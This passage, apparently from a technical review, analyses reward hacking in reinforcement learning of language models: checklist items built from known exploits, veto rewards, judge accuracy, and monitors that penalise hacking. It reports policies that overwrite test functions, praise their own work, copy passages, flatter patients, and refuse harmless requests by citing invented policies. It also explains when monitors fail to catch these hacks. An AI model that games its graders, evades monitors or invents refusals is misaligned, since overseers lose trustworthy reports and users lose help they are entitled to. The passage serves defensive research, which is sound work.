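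Excluding a response has a weaker effect than giving it a score of zero. When other responses in the group score above zero, a zero produces a negative advantage and makes the exploit less likely, while an excluded response has no direct effect on the policy. The report also mentions penalties for reward hacking during reinforcement learning but gives no details. Blocking doesn't really apply to ordinary instruction following, because the exploit is part of the response's text and there is no separate action to stop.

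None of these developers measured the effect of their check separately. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues write that theirs made training markedly more stable and let them train for longer, because it reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made earlier runs useless. They publish no numbers for this and no results from a run without the check. Their model's average gain of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks reflects the whole method. The reports on Kimi K2 and IQuest-Q1 do not compare training with and without their checks at all.

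A proper test would train two policies using checklists that differ only in the added items, repeat this with several random seeds, and have a judge not used in the reward measure both how often the exploit occurs and how good the responses are. The closest to this is Guo and colleagues' comparison of training with and without IntentCheck, but IntentCheck doesn't depend on a list of known exploits.

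### What an added item does to the reward

Even if the judge applies a new item perfectly, the exploit may still raise a response's score, depending on how the verdicts are combined. For example, a checklist might have seven equally weighted criteria, like the one for the hiking guide. An honest response that meets five of them scores 5/7. Another response is no better but claims to meet all seven, and the judge believes it and awards 7/7.

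Now the developer adds Meta's two criteria. The honest response passes both. The exploit fails the one about self-evaluation but is complete, so it passes the other. The table shows the resulting rewards. In the veto row, the self-evaluation check is not part of the sum and sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails it. The last column gives the exploit's GRPO advantage in a group with three such honest responses:

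| Reward | Honest response | Exploit | Exploit's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional, original checklist | 5/7 | 7/7 | +1.73 |
| Fractional, two items added | 7/9 | 8/9 | +1.73 |
| All-or-nothing, original checklist | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| All-or-nothing, two items added | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fractional, with a veto | 5/7 | 0 | −1.73 |

Under the fractional reward, the exploit still earns more than the honest response, even though the judge caught it. The added items shrink its lead from 0.29 to 0.11, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor, so the exploit's advantage doesn't change. In a real group, the honest responses' scores would vary, so the smaller lead would reduce that advantage somewhat. With an equal mix of the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards, the exploit would still earn more, at 0.44 to the honest response's 0.39.

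A heavier weight can. Let $T$ be the total weight of the original criteria, $g$ the weight of those that the exploit falsely gets credit for, and $w$ the weight of the item that forbids it. (The completeness item adds the same amount to both responses, so it can be left out.) The honest response wins if

$$\frac{T-g+w}{T+w} > \frac{T}{T+w}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w > g$$

The new item must outweigh the total false credit. In the example $g$ is 2, so an item of weight 1 is not enough. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, one Pitfall item (0.9) could not offset one false pass on an Essential criterion (1.0). A general claim of success may earn credit on several criteria, in which case $g$ grows with the length of the checklist.

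If the judge makes mistakes on the new item, the weight has to be higher still. Suppose the judge misses the exploit with probability $m$ and wrongly fails an honest response with probability $f$. The item then gives the honest response an average lead of only $w(1-f-m)$, and the condition becomes

$$w > \frac{g}{1-f-m}$$

With $g = 2$, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the item needs a weight of about 2.7.

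Adding up points is a problem even without false credit, because points for some criteria can make up for failures on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a medical example in which a trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the example.

The all-or-nothing reward avoids this problem because the exploit fails the new item and earns zero. But the honest response also earns zero, because it failed two of the original criteria. If all four responses earn zero, the prompt provides no training signal. Training on that prompt no longer reinforces the exploit, but it doesn't make the exploit less common either.

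He and colleagues do not report how often the policy praised itself under each reward, so their comparison cannot show which reward design best resists gaming. The fractional reward may have done worse partly because self-praise still earned credit, or for some unrelated reason. The doubtful average for the equal mix, 55.7%, appears in both the preprint and the conference version. The same row also gives 55.7% as the score on single-turn prompts, so the average may be a copying mistake.

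A veto keeps partial credit for honest work and removes it for the exploit. With $V = 1$ if a response passes the check and 0 if it fails,

$$R = V \cdot R_{\text{frac}}$$

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues use a veto, which gives a score of zero to any response their check flags, whatever its other merits. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also treats critical violations, such as endless repetition or switching between languages, separately from the other criteria. Of the rewards in the table, only the veto pushes the policy away from the exploit in this group. However, a false alarm takes away an honest response's entire reward.

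### How accurate the check has to be

So far the judge has mostly applied the new item correctly, but in practice it will sometimes miss the exploit. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the number of misses that training can tolerate depends on how hard the prompt is. Let $m$ be the probability that the check misses the exploit, $f$ the probability that it wrongly fails an honest response, and $s$ the probability that an honest response meets all the other criteria. We assume the judge always accepts the exploit on those other criteria.

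The exploit then earns a reward of 1 only when the check misses it, so its expected reward is $m$. An honest response has to meet the other criteria and also avoid a false alarm, so its expected reward is $s(1-f)$ if the two are independent. The exploit pays when

$$m > s(1-f)$$

This matches the expected advantage worked out from Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where a pattern spreads if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses on average. When most responses in the group are honest, the average acceptance rate is close to $s(1-f)$.

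Suppose the check wrongly fails 5% of honest responses. On a prompt where half of honest attempts meet all the other criteria, the exploit gets less reward on average than an honest attempt as long as the check misses fewer than 47.5% of exploits. On a prompt where only one attempt in twenty meets them, the limit is 4.75%. A check that misses 20% of exploits would be good enough for the first prompt and far too weak for the second. The check's average accuracy across prompts doesn't show this difference, which matters because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. GRPO also reinforces a rare success most strongly on hard prompts, so an exploit that gets past the check there has a large effect.

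The assumption that the judge always accepts the exploit on the other criteria is rather pessimistic for self-praise. A policy usually adds the claim to a real attempt, which may succeed by itself, and the claim rescues only some of the attempts that fail. If it rescues a failing attempt with probability $c$, the exploit pays when

$$m\,\bigl[s + (1-s)\,c\bigr] > s(1-f)$$

With $c = 0.3$, the tolerable miss rate rises to 73% on the first prompt and 14% on the second, so the second, harder prompt still needs a much more accurate check.

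With a veto on a fractional reward, honest responses earn something even when they fail a few criteria. If an honest response meets a share $h$ of the criteria on average, its expected reward is $h(1-f)$. An exploit with full marks on the checklist pays when

$$m > h(1-f)$$

Since an honest response that meets most criteria is much more common than one that meets all of them, $h$ is usually much larger than $s$. The table compares the two rewards with a third, in which the developer simply adds the check as an eighth criterion of equal weight. It returns to the assumption that the judge gives the exploit full marks on the other seven criteria, and sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. Each entry is the highest miss rate at which the exploit still doesn't pay:

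| Chance that an honest response meets each criterion | All-or-nothing | Fractional with a veto | Fractional with an eighth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 76% | exploit always pays |
| 60% | 2.7% | 57% | exploit always pays |

The all-or-nothing column is calculated as if the seven criteria were independent, so the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly, from 70% in the first row to under 3% in the last. Real failures tend to cluster in the same responses, so the actual chances would be somewhat higher. The last column shows why an ordinary extra criterion is a weak defence. Once honest responses fail more than about one criterion on average, the exploit scores higher than they do, even if the judge catches it every time.

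By this measure a veto is the most forgiving choice, but only if false alarms are rare and evenly spread, which they probably are not. If a user asks the model to assess its own draft, a favourable assessment is part of the answer, so a check for self-praise may fail nearly every honest response. With $f$ close to 1, honest responses earn almost nothing, and an exploit that the check sometimes misses earns more. A developer could make an exception for such requests, but the judge couldn't apply it, because the Rubicon prompt shows it only the response.

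## How reliably the judge applies the checklist

Developers usually give a checklist item derived from an exploit to the same judge that the policy has already exploited. The item may still work, since detecting self-praise, for example, is easier than determining whether a response meets every other requirement. But if the judge misses the exploit too often, training keeps reinforcing it, and an obvious remedy is to use a better judge.

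### Training the judge on human verdicts

To train RIFL's judge, He and colleagues had human annotators work through the checklist for each response and record a verdict and a reason for every criterion. The judge first learned to imitate these records on about 5,000 prompts. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'. The researchers compared each version with held-out human verdicts:

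| Judge | Agreement with humans (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

F1 combines precision and recall. Taking "met" as the positive verdict, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's passes that humans agree with, and recall $R$ is the share of the humans' passes that the judge also gives:

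$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A judge with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.83 has an F1 of 0.73, and so does a judge with the two numbers reversed. But 35% of the first judge's passes are undeserved, compared with 17% of the second's. F1 therefore doesn't measure how much undeserved reward the trained judge still gives. By F1, o3-mini, which graded RIFL's benchmark results, agrees with humans no better than the judge used in training, though it may make different mistakes.

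He and colleagues write that training the judge "can help to mitigate" reward hacking. Their evidence is again qualitative. On the dragon-themed invitation, the policy with the untrained judge kept recounting its exclamation marks, while the policy with the trained judge wrote one clean invitation and stopped. But that invitation contains ten exclamation marks, and the prompt allows only five. The self-praising jokes about numbers probably came from a policy with the trained judge too, since that comparison was meant to isolate the two added criteria. If so, training the judge on human verdicts was not enough to stop the self-praise.

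### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study from Meta and Yale, is a much fuller test of whether better judges resist gaming. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before scoring, then went through GRPO with the reward

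$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the smaller judge's. This reward is lenient, since a judge that is off by three points still earns 0.89. In practice, this stage mostly taught the judges to produce well-formed output.

The researchers then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Policies hacked the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

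A Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing an invented policy, and then to vouch for its own refusal. The researchers found this behavior consistently in the 100 responses they inspected. Training against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges had looked successful because the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

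These refusals also fooled a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares two responses, the policy beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time, close to o3's 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. The two Qwen policies did not do as well, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

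The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses would not have predicted any of this. The table measures agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, reads a checklist | 89.7 | collapsed |
| 4B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | collapsed |
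| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | collapsed |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | very high |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | very high |

The judge with the highest agreement led to hacking, while the 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to very high gold scores despite lower agreement. The researchers conclude that an effective judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. A less favorable explanation is that the smaller judges also copied the gold judge's blind spots, so the same responses fooled them all. The policies' responses fit this explanation, but it is incomplete, because those responses also fooled GPT-4.1, and none of the judges had learned from it.

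The study also comes closest to testing exploit-derived rules with a strong judge. The judge's prompt already contained rules against exploits from earlier runs. After discovering the false refusals, the researchers rewrote the prompt to target them and added rules to the system prompt. GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect the refusals. This is a bad sign for exploit-derived checklist items, but the judge was told to use the rules to give one overall score. A separate yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the response refuses a harmless request, might have worked better.

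### Are single criteria easier to judge?

One argument for checklists is that narrow questions are easier to answer correctly. He and colleagues argue that a complex instruction usually breaks down into simpler ones, each relatively easy to verify. Items built from observed exploits should be among the easiest, because many concern surface features of the response.

There is some evidence that a checklist helps a judge. In the reasoning-judge study, giving an untrained Qwen3-14B a checklist written by the gold judge raised its agreement with that judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, the checklist raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7. Qwen apparently still gave one overall score after reading the checklist, so the experiment measures how much having the criteria helps, not how accurately the model judges each one.

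Judges look less reliable when their verdicts on single criteria are measured directly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. One of these, RubricEval, tests judges on single criteria for instruction following. On the harder half of the disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not, so guessing would give 50%. Typical criteria are presumably easier, but training against a judge can push a policy toward atypical cases.

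Errors also add up over a checklist. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reports a judge that scores 95.0% of criteria correctly but gets every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though its checklists average about three items. At the same accuracy per criterion, and with independent errors, a judge using a seven-item checklist would get every item right for about 70% of responses.

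If checklists do help, greater accuracy may not be the reason. Gupta and Joshi point out that Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of judges. A judge that applied every criterion perfectly would still miss whatever the checklist omits, which is partly why responses got worse even under Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge.

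### Giving the judge less to do

Developers can make the judge's task smaller instead of making the judge better at a hard task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, does this in two ways. Its method was designed for questions about images, but much of it would work for text.

One way to make the checks more reliable is to let programs check whatever they can. A language model first extracts a value from the response, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and a program compares it with the target. For the hiking guide, a model could extract the duration of each hike and a program could check that it has the form "Xhrs Xmins". The extracted value must come from the response. If the model instead extracted "yes, the format is correct" and the program checked for "yes", the model would still be making the judgement.

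The other measure is to give the model only what it needs. The extractor is not given the target answer, since it might copy the target instead of extracting an answer from the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, since either might work out the answer from it and credit a response that never gave one. Zhao and colleagues suspected a similar problem in mathematics, where hiding the question made the judge accept far fewer empty answers.

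To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 1,000 responses that should fail, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the judge wrongly credited, and its accuracy on ordinary responses:

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
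| Judge also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limit on what the model sees | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checks by programs | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Both measures help modestly. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changes and is highest without the programs, so a developer who compared designs only on that accuracy would choose one of the weaker ones. Even small differences in false credit could matter in training, but the researchers did not train policies with and without each measure. Their full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but that gain also reflects richer criteria and a different way of combining them.

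Even with both measures, the judge wrongly credited 18% of criteria on adversarial responses. If it missed an exploit at that rate in the earlier seven-criterion example, with an all-or-nothing reward, the exploit would get slightly less reward on average than honest responses that meet each criterion 80% of the time. It would get much more than honest responses that meet each criterion 60% of the time.

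Many instruction-following criteria concern tone or depend on earlier turns, so neither measure fully applies to them. Restricting the evidence works better for a self-praise check, because the judge usually needs to see only the response.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Developers can also look for a grader's mistakes before a policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents a method for this called REFORM, which applies to learned reward models rather than to judges with checklists.

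To find bad responses that score well, REFORM uses a policy trained to imitate the worse response in each pair of a preference dataset. This policy proposes several likely next tokens, and the search picks the token $t$ that maximises

$$r(x,\, y_{<i},\, t) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(t \mid x,\, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $r$ is the reward model's score for the text including $t$, and $\pi^{-}$ is the policy that writes bad responses. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search favours fluent text over a high score. Repeating this step produces a response that should be bad but that the reward model scores highly. The opposite search finds good responses that score badly.

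REFORM keeps a bad response only if it outscores the good response in the original pair, and a good response only if it scores below the original bad one. It adds these cases to the training data, ranked correctly, and retrains the reward model. The search covers 5% of the original pairs, and the training set grows by about 10%.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses with padding, repetition, capitalised words or misspellings. On average these changes misled the new models less than the old ones, though capitalisation misled them slightly more. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both drops could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as good as those trained with the old ones, or slightly less harmful.

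REFORM mainly beat simpler searches at finding good responses that score too low. For bad responses that score too high, which are the ones a policy can exploit, random edits and prompted variations worked about as well. REFORM's search also needs a new score for every candidate token, which would be very slow with a language-model judge that writes out its reasoning. A checklist judge would therefore need a search that takes less compute.

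AdvJudge-Zero, one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, applies a similar idea to language-model judges. It searches for short strings that flip a judge's verdict, then fine-tunes the judge to reject them. Over ten GRPO runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. This is stronger evidence than a static test, but a new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that REFORM finds every failure either.

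### Which way the judge errs

Gupta and Joshi find that language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one of their examples, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to math problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

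If errors were random, it would matter little in theory whether the judge wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected responses, since both errors shrink a correct response's average lead equally. Errors that a policy can trigger are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi cite an arithmetic experiment in which the grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy's first-attempt success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response.

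In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied the direction of a judge's errors. In their setting, a computer program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in each and calculate the true score exactly.

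They trained the policy for 150 steps against graders with different flaws. The true score was 0.73 before training:

| Grader | Usual error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Accepts any set of features that guarantees the decision | too generous | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | too generous | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | too harsh | 0.82 |
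| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | too harsh | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | slightly too harsh | 0.87 |

(Two numbers indicate two runs.) The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features when trained against the generous graders. These graders could not detect the problem because naming every feature always guarantees the decision.

The heavy random noise did about as much total damage as the generous graders. The difference in direction appears only after adjusting for how badly each grader ranks responses. Arunkumar and colleagues fit the loss in true score as

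$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is how often the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards differ within a group, so that the policy learns something. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for generous graders and 0.77 for harsh ones, a ratio of about 2.3. In a repetition with different software and models, the ratio was 3.2, with a range of uncertainty from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the damage did not replicate: one generous grader cost 0.22 points in the original runs and only 0.02 to 0.10 in the ten new ones. So there is fairly good evidence that generous errors are worse, but little about how much worse.

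The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it was tested in only one run and its job was narrow. It identified which features an explanation mentioned, much like the extractor in the Huawei design, and a program did the rest.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend making a grader too harsh rather than too generous if a developer must choose. For checklist items built from observed exploits, whether this helps depends on the reward formula. Suppose one check misses 20% of exploits and wrongly fails 5% of honest responses, while a stricter version misses 5% and wrongly fails 20%. If the item is part of a weighted sum, both versions need the same weight to deter the exploit, because only the sum of the two error rates matters. Under an all-or-nothing reward, suppose one honest response in five meets all the other criteria, and the judge always accepts the exploit on those criteria. With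 the lenient check, the exploit gets a higher average reward than an honest response, 0.20 compared with 0.19. With the strict check, the exploit averages 0.05 and an honest response 0.16.

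## Whether a fixed checklist survives further training

Suppose a developer finds an exploit, adds a criterion that forbids it, and then trains for much longer without changing the checklist again. The argument that the policy will end up gaming the judge anyway has five premises:

1. The checklist forbids only exploits that somebody has already seen.
2. The judge also accepts other kinds of bad response.
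3. The policy writes at least one of these kinds often enough for training to reinforce it.
4. Those responses earn more reward than honest ones.
5. Training runs long enough for the habit to spread.

If all five premises are true, a new exploit will replace the old one. Any list is almost certainly incomplete, but whether the other four premises hold depends on the judge, the policy, the prompts and the length of the run. In some experiments one of these premises fails and the policy never starts hacking.

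### What a list leaves out

Xiaomi's engineers found exploits they had missed in the coding tasks used to train *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a family of language models. In many of these tasks, an agent must repair a bug in an old version of a software project. Agents had learned to look up the published repair instead, for example by installing a newer release of the same package and copying from it. The engineers deleted leftover files that could reveal a solution, removed later versions from the project's history and restricted network access.

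They then had an AI agent search the cleaned environments for remaining exploits, starting from examples of the known ones. It found many that nobody had seen during training. After the engineers fixed those, another search found more, and they repeated the process until the agent found nothing in any environment. They still expected the policy to find more shortcuts and kept auditing its work during training.

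A similar search would be harder in instruction following. A written response has no cached files to exploit. In coding, the tests show immediately whether an exploit works, and there is usually a known correct repair to compare it with. With written responses, an agent that searches for a judge's mistakes needs a second judge to confirm that the response is bad.

How broadly the developer words each item also matters. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, tested a penalty based on seven literal features of the code. After 120 steps, 10.5% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were still cheats. When the penalty combined those features with others, 1.2% were, and the policy did not learn to evade this broader penalty within 240 steps.

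### What the judge still accepts

A judge with few weaknesses doesn't need many prohibitions. Lyu and colleagues trained six policies against xVerify-0.5B, a small model built to compare answers with a reference. It accepted each of their 14 exploit patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. But only three of those runs used hard problems, and no policy exploited any judge in the study on easy ones. The researchers didn't train against the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The two patterns it sometimes accepts would have earned fewer than 0.17 rewards per step, compared with at least 1.92 for every pattern that spread in the main runs.

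These results show that a good judge can make a list of known exploits almost unnecessary. But the 14 patterns came from attacks on earlier judges, and the task was to compare a math answer with a reference. A judge that rejects all 14 may still have weaknesses nobody has tested for, especially if its criteria are open-ended.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, let a policy search for such weaknesses. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems in an environment that checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which the solution can overwrite with one that always passes. The researchers did not plant this exploit or mention it in the prompt. They ran every configuration ten times, for 400 steps each.

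Without any defence, the policy learned to overwrite the tests in all ten runs. The researchers then added a *monitor*, an additional grader that lowers the reward when it detects hacking. One monitor was the language model Qwen3 235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking that did not name this loophole. Most runs with this monitor still ended in hacking.

The hacks also looked different with the monitor. A block of explanation followed the code in 29% of them, up from 5% without the monitor, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also up from 5%. A few printed the message "All tests passed!", which resembles the self-praise seen in instruction following. The monitor was only slightly less accurate on hacks with these features (correlations between −0.02 and −0.04). The share of comments in the code had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.12), but comments did not become more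 common. The visible tricks therefore explain little of the monitor's failure, and a developer who wrote new checklist items from them would probably miss most of what caused it.

Wong and colleagues also compared four language models as monitors. All four were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. The policy solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Letting the monitor reason first helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

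### What the policy can produce

A weakness in the judge is harmless if the policy never writes the response that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues ran three controls without planted exploits, using their most vulnerable judge and hard problems. None of these policies began hacking within 300 steps, while all three policies in the matching runs with planted exploits did. In another run without planted exploits, against a different weak judge, the policy used known kinds of exploit in only five of 76,800 responses.

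Their figures also give a rough idea of how long such a policy would need. Before exploitation set in, each pattern that spread in the main runs had collected at least 234 rewards. The untouched policy wrote about 0.028 responses of the known kinds per step. Even if the judge accepted every one, collecting 234 rewards at that rate would take about 8,400 steps:

$$\frac{234}{0.028} \approx 8{,}400$$

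Reinforcement speeds this up. The patterns that spread first were rewarded at up to 2.6 times their initial rate. Even at that rate, more than 3,000 steps would remain. For this policy and these 14 patterns, the checklist would hardly ever matter.

Qwen3-4B, however, found the test-overwriting loophole by itself in every run. Overwriting a function is ordinary in a program, and the prompt gives a programmer a reason to think about tests, whereas answering a math problem with a lone bracket is odd, so the difference is not only model size. The exploits seen in instruction following are more like overwriting a function, because a model that has learned to write helpful answers already produces summaries, reassurances and tidy headings. A policy there may need little luck to find its next exploit.

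### Blocking one exploit at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one known exploit blocked, to see what happens when a developer forbids it. A rule rejected every response that used the exploit, and the judge graded the rest as before. The rule is stricter than a checklist item, because a language-model judge applying the item would miss some cases.

All four policies still learned to exploit the judge. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This did not change which exploit came first, because the policies had been exploiting a different pattern. In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally spread first. The policies moved to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

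The delay was short because the policies already had a substitute pattern. The timing formula fitted to the main runs predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 4 rewards per step would take over at about step 67, and one with an exposure of 3 at about step 91, so blocking the first would gain the developer only about 23 steps. If the next pattern had an exposure of 0.5, it would take over at about step 574, a delay of roughly 500 steps, though the researchers tested only 300 steps. They had planted all 14 patterns in every policy, so a substitute was always available. The blocked runs show that exploitation moves easily to another pattern when a policy already has alternatives, but they don't measure how often ordinary policies have them.

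Studies of retrieval-based answering, where a model answers questions from passages it is given, show the same thing without planted exploits. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded answers for the share of sentences that a checking model found supported by the passages. Copying is an easy way to raise this reward. On one set of questions, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. The researchers trained the model with GRPO alone, with an added KL penalty, and with an added penalty for copying:

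| Training | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Words per answer | Expected answers found | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 73.5 | 45.5% | 87.1 |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 13.7 | 27.6% | 98.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 60.0 | 41.8% | 92.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 36.9 | 20.2% | 92.0 |

An empty sentence here is one the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The copy penalty reduced copying from 72.8% to 11.8%. But the model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions, and its answers contained fewer of the expected facts than after GRPO alone. The reward still ended above its starting point, so a developer who tracked only the reward and the copying rate would have judged the fix a success.

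A penalty can also make the exploit itself more common. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer from retrieved passages, using word-overlap measures in place of the criteria that language-model judges score. The experiment combined two treatments, a format penalty and a step called cleaning, with six matched seeds. The rate of verbatim copying was 0.99 with the format penalty, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone. Because the experiment's lower figure comes from training with cleaning, it doesn't show how much copying would occur without either treatment.

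The copying reduced accuracy. Nagori tested policies on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and counted only answers that the policy stated itself. The policies trained in the study averaged 0.21 accuracy, down from 0.51 before training. Policies that copied more were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74 across 12 policies. Another habit, repeating the question inside a tagged section, did not reduce accuracy. If a policy can earn its reward through a harmless exploit, forbidding that exploit could push the policy towards a harmful one.

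Learned reward models show a similar shift. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO, with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The result held over four seeds at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was the zero-penalty control.

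### Whether the next exploit pays

For an exploit to spread, it has to earn more than the honest work the policy is capable of, which may be much less than perfect work. The medical environment built by Wong and colleagues illustrates this. Each patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is right half the time. The policy earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. A policy that always agrees with the patient therefore earns

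$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

on average. A policy that always gave the right answer would earn 1.0, so Wong and colleagues call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy. But a policy that ignores the patient's suggestion earns roughly its own accuracy, so agreeing with the patient pays better unless that accuracy is above about 75%. The policy did learn to be sycophantic.

In the coding environment, a monitor can reverse the comparison. A solution that passes the tests earns 3.0, plus 0.5 for code that runs, and a flagged response loses 3.0. Let $s$ be the share of problems the policy can solve honestly, and let $a$ be the monitor's accuracy, with errors equally likely on hacks and honest attempts. The average rewards are

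$$R_{\text{hack}} = 3.5 - 3a, \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.35$, a hack earns 0.80 and an honest attempt 1.25, which match the figures Wong and colleagues give. Setting the two equal shows that honest work pays better only when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

At a solve rate of 35%, the monitor has to be more than 82.5% accurate. At 20%, the policy's starting rate on the researchers' standard problems, it has to be more than 90% accurate, and at 49%, its rate on an easier set, about 75.5% is enough. Without a monitor, using the easier set reduced the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60% and delayed the start of hacking by about 70 steps.

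These formulas assume that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues created such monitors by flipping some of the true labels, and found that those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor's accuracy falls as the policy learns to write hacks that the monitor misses, and hacking starts to increase the policy's reward. This is a serious problem for exploit-derived items, because a developer usually measures their accuracy only once, before the policy has trained against them.

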